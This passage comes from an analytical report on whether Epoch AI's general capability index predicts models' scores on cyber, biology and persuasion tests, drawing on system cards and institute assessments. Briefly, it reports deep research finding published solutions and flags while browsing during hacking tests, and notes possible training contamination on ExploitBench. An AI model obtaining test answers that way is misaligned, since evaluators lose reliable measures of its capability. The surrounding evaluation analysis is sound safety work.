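Evaluators rarely know enough about published scores to make these corrections. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of results for the benchmarks in their study and found no stated token limit in 69% of them. A general score built from such results mixes different budgets, so some of the gap between a model's general score and its cyber score may come from unreported limits. New cyber tests are easier to correct. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and the same attempts would give the model's score at every budget up to 50 million tokens. The scores at lower budgets would still be approximate, because a model told it has only 1 million tokens may work differently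 from one with 50 million.

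## Early reasoning models against larger models without reasoning training

An evaluator can measure a group shift only by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models that have similar general scores and have taken the same dangerous-capability tests. Both kinds of model were at the frontier only from September 2024 to about mid-2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Its non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

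OpenAI made GPT-4.5 by taking the approach behind GPT-4o and scaling up the pretraining. It described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model, and refined it with fine-tuning and human feedback rather than reinforcement learning on long reasoning. GPT-4o is also the likely predecessor of o1, so GPT-4.5 and o1 probably came from roughly the same starting point, one through more pretraining and the other through reasoning training.

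GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.4, GPT-4.5 has 137.6, the small reasoning model o3-mini has 141.5, and o1 has 142.7. GPT-4.5's 90% interval overlaps slightly with o3-mini's but not with o1's. If the one-factor ordering holds, GPT-4.5 should usually score below both reasoning models.

### The GPT-4.5 system card

In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) compared the model with o1, o3-mini and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Deep research has no ECI, but OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, whose released version has an ECI of 147.1. The table adds figures from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep research System Card*, both published in the four weeks before the GPT-4.5 card. All scores are percentages for models after safety training. Deep research had web access on the biology tests but not on the hacking or persuasion tests.

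| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | o1 | Deep research | Order of GPT-4.5, o3-mini and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ECI* | *137.6* | *141.5* | *142.7* | – | |
| Hacking, high-school level | 53 | 61 | – | 82 | Follows the ECI |
| Hacking, collegiate level | 16 | 21 | about 20 | 55 | GPT-4.5 last, as expected |
| Hacking, professional level | 2 | 21 | – | 47 | Follows the ECI |
| Virology troubleshooting | 56 | 53 | 59 | 55 | GPT-4.5 ahead of o3-mini |
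| BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | 29 | 38 | above 29 | above 38 | GPT-4.5 last, as expected |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 18 | 23 | 24 | 28 | Follows the ECI |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 72 | 63 or less | 63–68 | 72 | GPT-4.5 first |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 85 | 86 | 86 | 90 | GPT-4.5 last, by 1 point |
| MakeMePay, share of payments | 57 | below 57 | below 57 | 36 | GPT-4.5 first |
| MakeMeSay, share of wins | 72 | 62 | below 72 | 24 | GPT-4.5 first |
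| SWE-bench Verified | 38 | 39 | 48 | 68 | Follows the ECI |
| Coding interview | 79 | 92 | – | 79 | Follows the ECI |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | 20 | – | slightly below 20 | 46 | GPT-4.5 ahead of o1 |

GPT-4.5 outscores at least one reasoning model that has a higher ECI on five of the fourteen tests, most clearly on the two persuasion games. On all the hacking tests, the reasoning models with higher ECIs outscore GPT-4.5.

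The order on the hacking tests is what the ECI predicts, but the size of the gaps is not. These tests are capture-the-flag exercises, and OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at every task. Suppose that each level has a slope of 0.15. GPT-4.5's scores and the differences in ECI then give the following predictions, with o3's ECI standing in for deep research's:

| Level | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, predicted | o3-mini, actual | Deep research, predicted | Deep research, actual |
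|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 53% | 67% | 61% | 82% | 82% |
| Collegiate | 16% | 25% | 21% | 44% | 55% |
| Professional | 2% | 4% | 21% | 8% | 47% |

The reasoning models did roughly as well as their general scores predict at the two easier levels, but far better than predicted at the professional level. A steeper slope could not plausibly explain this, because o3-mini's score alone would require a slope of about 0.67, three times that of ARC-AGI. The shift that Meng and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench was also on the hard problems.

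The professional result depends on few tasks. The collection has just over 100 tasks, so if 40 are professional, GPT-4.5 solved about one and o3-mini about eight. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but GPT-4.5's 2% is an imprecise baseline for the predictions. If its true rate were 5%, the predictions would rise to 9% for o3-mini and 18% for deep research, still well below their actual scores. OpenAI also fixed the number of attempts rather than the number of tokens, so part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from the longer reasoning in each attempt.

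OpenAI rated both GPT-4.5 and o3-mini as low risk in cybersecurity, so the difference between them did not affect its decisions. Deep research was the first model it rated as medium risk in that category. An evaluator ranking these models by general capability would have put o3, and presumably deep research, at the top anyway.

### Biology and software

The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions, some with images, about what went wrong in an experiment. GPT-4o scored 41%. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining, scored 56%, and o1, which had reasoning training, scored 59%. GPT-4.5 is 8 ECI points above GPT-4o and o1 is 13 above it, so o1 gained less for each point of general capability. If o1's log-odds had improved as much per ECI point as GPT-4.5's, it would have scored about 65%. We would expect a shortfall like this if stored knowledge matters more on this test than in the ECI. However,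 the shortfall is only slightly larger than its standard error, and GPT-4.5's 3-point lead over o3-mini could also easily be chance.

The test of tacit knowledge supports the same explanation somewhat better. Its questions are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the protocol. GPT-4.5 matched deep research, which could look things up, and beat both o1 and o3-mini. Even before safety training, o3-mini scored only 68%. But OpenAI considered the earlier models' scores roughly equal, so a lead of 4 points is weak evidence.

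On ProtocolQA, reasoning seems to have helped instead. In each of its 108 questions, the model gets a published laboratory protocol with a serious error in it and a description of the failed result, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI took the questions from an existing multiple-choice dataset and removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own answer. The most useful comparison is between GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o1-preview, which has a slightly lower ECI of 135.8. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, while o1-preview scored about the same as o3-mini, which got 23%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o1-preview is only five or six questions.

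In these biology results, the larger model seems to do better than the reasoning models on tests of obscure facts and worse on tests that require working out an error. An evaluator who averaged all the tests could find no group shift even if both effects were real.

The software results are mixed too. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for a week and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. Its quick experiments put the model between GPT-4o and o1, as the ECI does. But GPT-4.5 did better than o1 on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance jobs with payment for each one completed. It earned $41,625 for writing code and $144,500 for choosing between other people's proposals, more than o1 on both. Tests written by software engineers check the code, so reasoning training should have helped o1 there. A checkable answer is evidently not enough to predict which kind of model will do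 better.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of the second premise, that dangerous-capability tests weigh the gains from reasoning training differently from the general index. Reasoning training and most general benchmarks mostly reward answers that a program can check. If the training raises a model's ECI mainly through such tasks, the ECI should predict performance least accurately on tasks with no right answer, such as changing a stranger's mind. A reasoning model that persuaded people as well as its ECI predicted would be evidence against the premise.

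In December 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested o1 and shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's release. They ran separate but complementary tests of biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. They did not test persuasion, so the evidence on persuasion for these models comes from OpenAI.

Two of OpenAI's tests are games between language models. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first or letting GPT-4o work it out. A program could score both games, so a developer could in principle train a model on them, but success depends on GPT-4o's reaction rather than on a correct answer.

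In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate in OpenAI's comparison, but it often asked for only $2 or $3. Deep research obtained payments in 36% of conversations but took 21% of all the money available, more than any other model, or about $58 per payment on average. The order of the models therefore depends on whether the evaluator measures how often they get paid or how much money they take, and neither is obviously the better measure of danger.

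GPT-4.5's lead on MakeMePay also depends on safety training. Before that training, o3-mini obtained payments in 79% of conversations, well above GPT-4.5's rate. OpenAI found that safety training reduced both the number of payments and the amount. GPT-4.5 may therefore have led because o3-mini was less likely to accept the role of con artist, rather than less able to play it.

This objection applies less to MakeMeSay, because models do not refuse to play it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of games. OpenAI reported 73% for o3-mini before safety training and 62% in the comparison with deep research. With a slope of 0.15, the general score would predict 82% for o3-mini, which is higher than both reported figures. But o3-mini falls below GPT-4.5 only at 62%, so the reversal depends on which figure is used.

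Deep research's result is harder to reconcile with a shift that all reasoning models share. It won only 24% of games, fewer than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had written a month earlier, after o3-mini's result, that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success on this task". Deep research scored at least 38 points below o3-mini, a much larger gap than the one between either o3-mini score and GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had prepared deep research to write long, structured reports, which is poor preparation for steering a casual conversation towards one word. This probably explains its score better than reasoning training does.

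OpenAI also ran two persuasion tests with people as judges. The first used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. Evaluators rated how persuasive human and model replies were. A reply by GPT-4o, o3-mini or o1 had an 80–90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply, with no clear difference between the models. In the second test, people chose between political messages by two models. GPT-4o beat o3-mini both before and after safety training, although o3-mini's ECI is about 12 points higher. o1 beat GPT-4o, but in only 53.3% of comparisons.

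These results suggest that persuasion hardly depended on general capability among these models, which is different from a group shift. If a test's slope is close to zero, the general ranking predicts scores poorly among non-reasoning models too, and reasoning training is not the cause. An evaluator who tested only the two models with the highest ECI would have missed GPT-4.5, the best of the released models at both games by the number of wins or payments. But correcting for reasoning training would not have improved the ranking much, because o3-mini and deep research were so far apart.

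A much larger study also found that general capability matters less than how developers prepare a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), a team led from the UK AI Security Institute, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model for persuasion after pretraining made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The team concluded that these methods were likely to matter more than further increases in model size.

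This is good evidence for part of the second premise, since later training can make two models of the same size differ greatly in persuasion. It does not establish that reasoning training has this effect, because the models in the study were trained specifically to persuade. The study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A general index that rewards correct answers might therefore give no credit for the persuasiveness that makes a model dangerous, or even lower the model's score.

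In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In OpenAI's early 2025 tests, by contrast, its models were persuasive by the standards of a Reddit forum, and the con artist's victim was another language model. The new result makes it more important to find the most persuasive models, but it does not show whether the general ranking would find them.

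OpenAI's own series of comparisons was short. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its revised safety framework tracked three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* shows that OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion, the kind of test on which GPT-4.5 had most clearly departed from the general ranking.

### Other differences between the models

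The two groups had different safety training, which can look like a group shift. OpenAI taught its reasoning models to reason about safety policies before answering. On a test using the most effective tenth of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), o1 scored 0.87 for safety and GPT-4.5 scored 0.34. If a dangerous-capability test includes requests that models may refuse, the reasoning models could score lower without being less capable.

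On some tests, released models refuse so consistently that their scores cannot rank them by capability. OpenAI asked models long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Before safety training, GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. Afterwards it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. Other released models also reliably refused. To compare the models' capabilities, an evaluator needs versions without safety training, which may be available only to the developer.

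Web access, by contrast, inflated scores. With browsing, deep research solved 91% of the collegiate hacking tasks within 12 attempts, up from 55% without it. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found that the agent had often come across published solutions, sometimes including the flag itself. Excluding attempts with such help lowered its single-attempt success rate from 56.8% to 39% on collegiate tasks and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. These lower rates were no better than its rates without browsing, within the margin of error. An evaluator who compared the browsing version with GPT-4.5 would therefore have attributed to reasoning a difference that came partly from web search.

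The software around a model can affect its score as much as its training does. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% with a standard setup that generates candidate fixes, well below o1's 48%, but 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, well above o1. In a test based on OpenAI's own code changes, o3-mini scored 0%, apparently because it kept calling a tool that did not exist. METR ran GPT-4.5 with software optimised for o1, which may have put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage. The hacking scores are more comparable, but o1 was tested on a slightly older set of tasks, fewer than 10% of which OpenAI later updated.

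GPT-4.5 is a single non-reasoning model from a single company, and it differs from o1 and o3-mini in more than reasoning training. It is larger, knows more, and had training aimed at natural conversation and emotional intelligence. Any of these differences could explain why it did well at persuasion, and an evaluator cannot separate their effects by running more or better tests on one model.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would make a better pair because they have the same size and pretraining. Comparing their persuasion scores would rule out the main alternative explanations for GPT-4.5's results, though not the effect of R1's other fine-tuning.

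Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off would show only the effect of thinking for longer. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include only one ECI for the model, 141.8, so an evaluator would also need a separate general score for each setting.

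## Cyber tests

In early 2025, evaluators could compare the hacking scores of GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, with those of reasoning models. That comparison is no longer possible among leading models, because they all have reasoning training. Evaluators can still check whether a model's general score predicts its score on the Cyber ECI, a capability score that uses only cyber tests, and whether the exceptions are related to reasoning training.

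### How the Cyber ECI works

Epoch AI calculates the Cyber ECI in four steps:

1. Add 34 cyber benchmarks to those behind the general ECI, and estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.
2. Keep the difficulties and slopes, and discard the capabilities.
3. Estimate each model's capability again from its cyber scores alone, by finding the value that brings the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.
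4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as on the general index.

The first step is to put the cyber benchmarks on the same scale as the others. Although cyber scores alone are enough to rank models, we need a shared scale to tell whether a model is better at cyber tasks than at mathematics.

Suppose a model has a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. It does as well on cyber tests as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, so its gap is +5. On a test with a slope of 0.15, a gap of 5 points is a residual of 0.75 in log-odds, which would raise a predicted score of 50% to 68%.

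Small gaps between Epoch AI's Cyber ECI and the general ECI shown next to it mean little, because the general ECI uses a newer statistical method and the two don't always update at the same time. A domain score may also depend on as few as two benchmarks.

The last step hides any long-run difference in pace between cyber ability and general capability. Suppose cyber ability grew one and a half times as fast as general capability, so that GPT-5 was 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in cyber and 20 points above it in general capability. The rescaling shrinks the 30 points to 20, so every model that kept to the faster pace has a gap of zero. A one-off jump still shows up after rescaling, so a model that is 6 points better at cyber tasks than the faster pace predicts has a gap of 4.

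The rescaling also distorts any shift shared by all reasoning models, because it fixes the scores of one ordinary model and one reasoning model. Suppose reasoning training added 4 points to every reasoning model's cyber ability. GPT-5 would then be 24 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet before rescaling and 20 after it. At a general ECI of 140, a reasoning model would have a Cyber ECI of 141.7 and an ordinary model 138.3, so most of the shift would remain. But a reasoning model with a general ECI of 160 would have a Cyber ECI of only 158.3. An evaluator who looked only at current models might conclude that they were slightly worse at cyber tasks than at everything else, even though they all had the same 4-point advantage. Comparing the Cyber ECIs of two models with equal general scores is therefore more informative than checking whether one model's Cyber ECI is above or below its general ECI.

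Among models from 2026, those differences could depend on the developer, as they do on two related indexes. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that across most generations, Anthropic's models have done better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and worse in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, are within a point of their general scores in mathematics. The gap has lasted through so many generations that it probably comes from what Anthropic trains its models to do.

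### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The largest departure from expectations in cyber came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that, instead of releasing it to the public, it gave access to partner organisations, which used it to secure their software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) used an early version of the Cyber ECI with about fifteen benchmarks. It compared each model with a straight-line trend through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges and a set of flawed financial programs. On some older benchmarks it was already close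 to the maximum score, which had made it look more like GPT-5.5 than it was.

Reasoning training alone can't explain the difference between these two models, because GPT-5.5 is also a reasoning model, according to its system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. The difference must come from something that varies among reasoning models, such as general capability, other training, or the amount of reasoning training and the problems used in it.

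General capability could explain a good part of a model's lead over the cyber trend, because the trend depends on dates and not on general scores. A model that is ahead of schedule at everything will also be ahead in cyber. GPT-5.5, however, has an ECI of 158.7, while Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models stood at 160.1 on its release date. That trend rises 14 points a year, which puts GPT-5.5 about a month behind in general capability, although it was 3 months ahead in cyber.

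Mythos Preview has no public general ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that its general capability also jumped, gaining about half a year's normal progress in two months. That argument relies on Anthropic's own version of the index, which Anthropic calculates mostly from internal benchmarks. The values are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* cautions. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the model does not break from the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models.

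Its successor's ECI is a rough substitute. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has safeguards that block dangerous requests, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5. If Mythos Preview had been equally capable in April, it would have been 3 points above the general trend, or about two and a half months ahead. That is less than half of its lead in cyber, though close to the bottom of the interval. By this calculation, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were 4 to 5 months further ahead in cyber than in general capability, so most of the difference between their cyber leads could be due to general capability.

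Direct comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, a public Anthropic model with an ECI of 157.7, suggest the same conclusion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, ran both models on two cyber tests and a private software test for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI gives Anthropic's figures for two more cyber tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
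|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (using known flaws in a browser component) | 38.1% | 57.2% | 0.78 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag) | 48.4% | 65.6% | 0.71 |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 16.6% | 29.2% | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test (triggering a crash) | 61.5% | 76.7% | 0.72 |
| *PortBench (translating programs, not a cyber test)* | *60.7%* | *80.1%* | *0.96* |

Mythos Preview's gain is almost the same on all four cyber tests, as we would expect if a single ability had risen. With a slope of 0.15, the gain is equivalent to about 5 ECI points, which would put the model at about 162.7, almost the same as Fable 5. It gained even more on PortBench, so the jump was not confined to cyber. The similarity of the four gains may be partly luck, since the tests need not have equal slopes, but a special cyber ability isn't needed to explain these results.

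Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis test whether a model can exploit a known weakness, and hardly test whether it can find a new one. A high Cyber ECI is therefore good evidence about exploiting weaknesses but weaker evidence about finding new ones. Evidence on finding them comes mainly from the partner organisations. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free credits for the search, so earlier models with the same funding might have found many of these flaws. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

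### Two checkpoints of one model

Much of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because evaluators had tested two different versions. AISI first tested an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber capability. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the early checkpoint completed the whole attack on the 32-step corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, although GPT-5.5 did better on various capture-the-flag tasks. The later checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. This is weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better than the early one, because two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the later one almost a fifth of the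 time. The industrial range gives stronger evidence. The later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

The two checkpoints have the same name and developer, and both count as reasoning models, so the label "reasoning model" can't explain the difference between them. That difference must come from whatever Anthropic did in between, which may have included more reasoning training. The amount and kind of that training could still explain it.

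A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* takes the gap between the checkpoints as a sign that models keep improving out of public view. A developer may hand over a checkpoint weeks before release, and an institute that finds it no better than rival models could be wrong about the released model. The general score can't correct this mistake if it comes from yet another version. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, because it had results on enough cyber benchmarks but too few others.

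Access restrictions create the same difficulty. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations out of general release. The most important cyber results then come from a restricted version rather than the public one used for general benchmarks.

### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, is a useful test of the general ranking because several developers have reported results on it, and Irregular has confirmed that the results are comparable. The model has to carry out an attack with many stages, and a run counts only if it completes the whole scenario. The table combines the results that Epoch AI collected with those in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Every model in the table is a reasoning model.

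| Model | Developer | General ECI | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | above 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 (as Fable 5) | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | – | 29.2% |
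| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 59% |

Models with both scores rank in the same order on the cyber test as on the ECI, even though they come from six developers. An evaluator who used the ECI to choose which of them to test for long cyberattacks would have chosen well.

A single slope does not fit the sizes of all the gaps. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the log-odds rise by 1.07 over 4.8 ECI points, a slope of about 0.22 per point. The same slope predicts 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to its actual 27%. For the three weakest models, it predicts between 5% and 7%, or five to seven successes if each had made 100 attempts, but none of them succeeded. Extrapolating upward from those zeros would have worked even less well, because a score of 0% is compatible with any slope and does not show when a model will begin to succeed.

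The scoring rule probably explains much of this. Suppose a model must complete all ten stages of a scenario. If it completes each stage 60% of the time, it finishes the scenario in 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per stage it finishes in 11%, and at 90% in 35%. Steady improvement on individual stages therefore produces a long run of zeros followed by a steep rise. The S-shaped curve in the ECI formula is too gentle at the bottom to match this pattern, so the misfit isn't evidence of a second ability.

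Irregular's account of the two open-weight models supports this explanation. GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages of an attack but never a whole scenario. Kimi K3 recovered better from failed approaches and became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. Irregular concludes that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed models mainly in reliability over long operations, and much less in basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

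At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so its scores also can't distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. An ordinary model such as GPT-4.5 would almost certainly score 0% too, whether or not reasoning training helps on such tasks.

### Similar general scores, different cyber scores

Models with similar scores on the general index should also have similar cyber scores, so comparing them is a stricter test. GPT-5.5's ECI is only 0.9 points above Opus 4.8's, and CAISI ran both on the same two cyber tests with the safeguards around the models switched off. With a slope of 0.15, Opus 4.8's scores predict 42% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, where it scored 40.7%, and 52% on CTF-Archive, where it scored 70.5%.

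The first prediction is almost exact, but the second is wrong by far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5's advantage over Opus 4.8, in units of d, is about zero on ExploitBench and 0.8 on CTF-Archive. A second ability covering all of cyber should have changed both results. GPT-5.5 seems to be strong specifically at capture-the-flag tasks, where it also beat the early Mythos checkpoint in AISI's tests. One possible reason is that OpenAI's training data included more material like CTF-Archive's challenges, which are public and come from a teaching platform.

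The narrower strength also changes which model ranks first. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench and trails it by 4.9 on CTF-Archive. The ExploitBench difference is more than ten times its standard error, but the CTF-Archive difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the reversal might disappear in a second run. On both tests, the other models rank in the order the ECI predicts: GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and, on CTF-Archive, DeepSeek V4 Pro last with an estimated 32%.

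Anthropic's advantage in software engineering does not carry over to these results. If programming skill made Claude models better at cyber tasks than their general scores predict, Opus 4.8 should have outscored a model with nearly the same ECI on at least one of the two tests, but it did not.

Open-weight models show no common pattern either. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which puts its cyber ability slightly ahead of its general capability. UK AISI also measured a smaller cyber gap between open and closed models than the 6 to 10 months it had found for 2025 models.

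Kimi K3 did somewhat worse on ExploitBench than its general score predicts. Its ECI is almost the same as Opus 4.8's, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32%, compared with Opus 4.8's 38.1% in CAISI's earlier tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier tests and 24% in the later ones, so scores from the two assessments are only roughly comparable. Depending on whether we adjust for this difference, Kimi K3's shortfall is equivalent to between 1 and 3 ECI points, which is within the uncertainty of its general score.

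The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, training a model on another model's output, explains the shortfall. That would make sense if the models that produced the training output refused most hacking requests, because that output would then contain few examples of hacking.

The wide margin in that title refers to the gap with the models that did best on the tests, which the general score explains much less well. On the corporate range, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. If we treat the share of steps as a score, the gain from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 implies a slope of about 0.15. At that slope, a model would need an ECI of about 171 to reach step 28.5, but the highest ECI at the time was 162.5. On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged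 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). They built exploits of the most serious kind for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none of that kind.

Some of this excess is a selection effect, because the assessment picked the comparison models for their cyber results. But the excess also appears within one company's series of models. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI 2.4 points above GPT-5.5's, which predicts about 50% on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that it scored 78.5%. The two scores come from different evaluators, whose software and token budgets may have differed, but those differences would have to account for almost 30 points.

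So the departures among recent models vary with the developer's choices, the particular model and often the particular test. Some are large enough to mislead anyone forecasting a cyber score. Few would have misled an evaluator who was only choosing which models to test, because the models with unexpectedly high scores were already near the top of the general ranking. The exception is Mythos Preview, which was missing from the public ranking.

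### GPT-6 Astra

The newest results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026 and which already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three collections of cyber tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
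| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Whether the cyber gain is larger than the general score predicts depends on which general index is used. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites a version of the Artificial Analysis index in which Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Astra ranks fourth, behind three Claude models. By that measure, the general score explains almost none of the cyber gain, and an evaluator with time to test only the top three models would have left out one that more than doubled its predecessor's score on long attacks.

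The ECI could lead to a different conclusion. At the earlier models' slope of 0.22, the rise on CyScenarioBench from 27% to 59% corresponds to 6 ECI points, which would require an ECI of about 167. Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models predicts 165 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. A model slightly above the trend would therefore fit the general ranking without any extra ability specific to cyber tasks.

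A larger budget probably doesn't explain Astra's extra successes on FrontierCyber, because its successful runs cost much less than Sol's at the same assumed price per token.

The pattern within the cyber tests fits a single ability less well. In log-odds, Astra gained 2.3 on the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 0.9 on the medium ones and 1.1 on the hard ones. Irregular assigned these levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and Sol did equally well on all three, so the labels may not mean much. The result for evading detection is stronger evidence against a single ability. Models scored about 50% on this test, which left plenty of room for improvement. A 6-point gain in general ability with a slope of 0.15 would have raised the score to 72%, but it rose by only one percentage point. However, Irregular has only 22 short tasks across all three kinds, and if a model always solves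 half of the evasion tasks and never solves the rest, its average can stay at 50% even if its ability improves considerably.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with Sol's 78.5%, which might mean that Astra had seen solutions during training. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 20 other flaws. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on this version, which uses flaws from the previous three months. Because Astra has the maximum score on the original ExploitBench, that test can no longer measure how much stronger another model is, and a Cyber ECI that relied on it would understate any further gains.

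## Biology and chemistry tests

If reasoning training raises a model's general score without teaching it more facts, the model will do worse than that score predicts on biology and chemistry tests that mainly require recall, and it might do better than predicted on tests of laboratory problem-solving.

### Recall, troubleshooting and trials

The most widely used recall test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and a cybersecurity section, and it leaves out information too sensitive to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that the biology questions mainly test knowledge, including some practical knowledge that people gain in a laboratory. Amazon's safety report *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses WMDP to measure recall and other tests to measure understanding of procedures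 and planning.

Most WMDP questions need little or no step-by-step reasoning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP chemistry scores for 13 open-weight models that could not write anything before answering. The evaluators counted whichever letter from A to D each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

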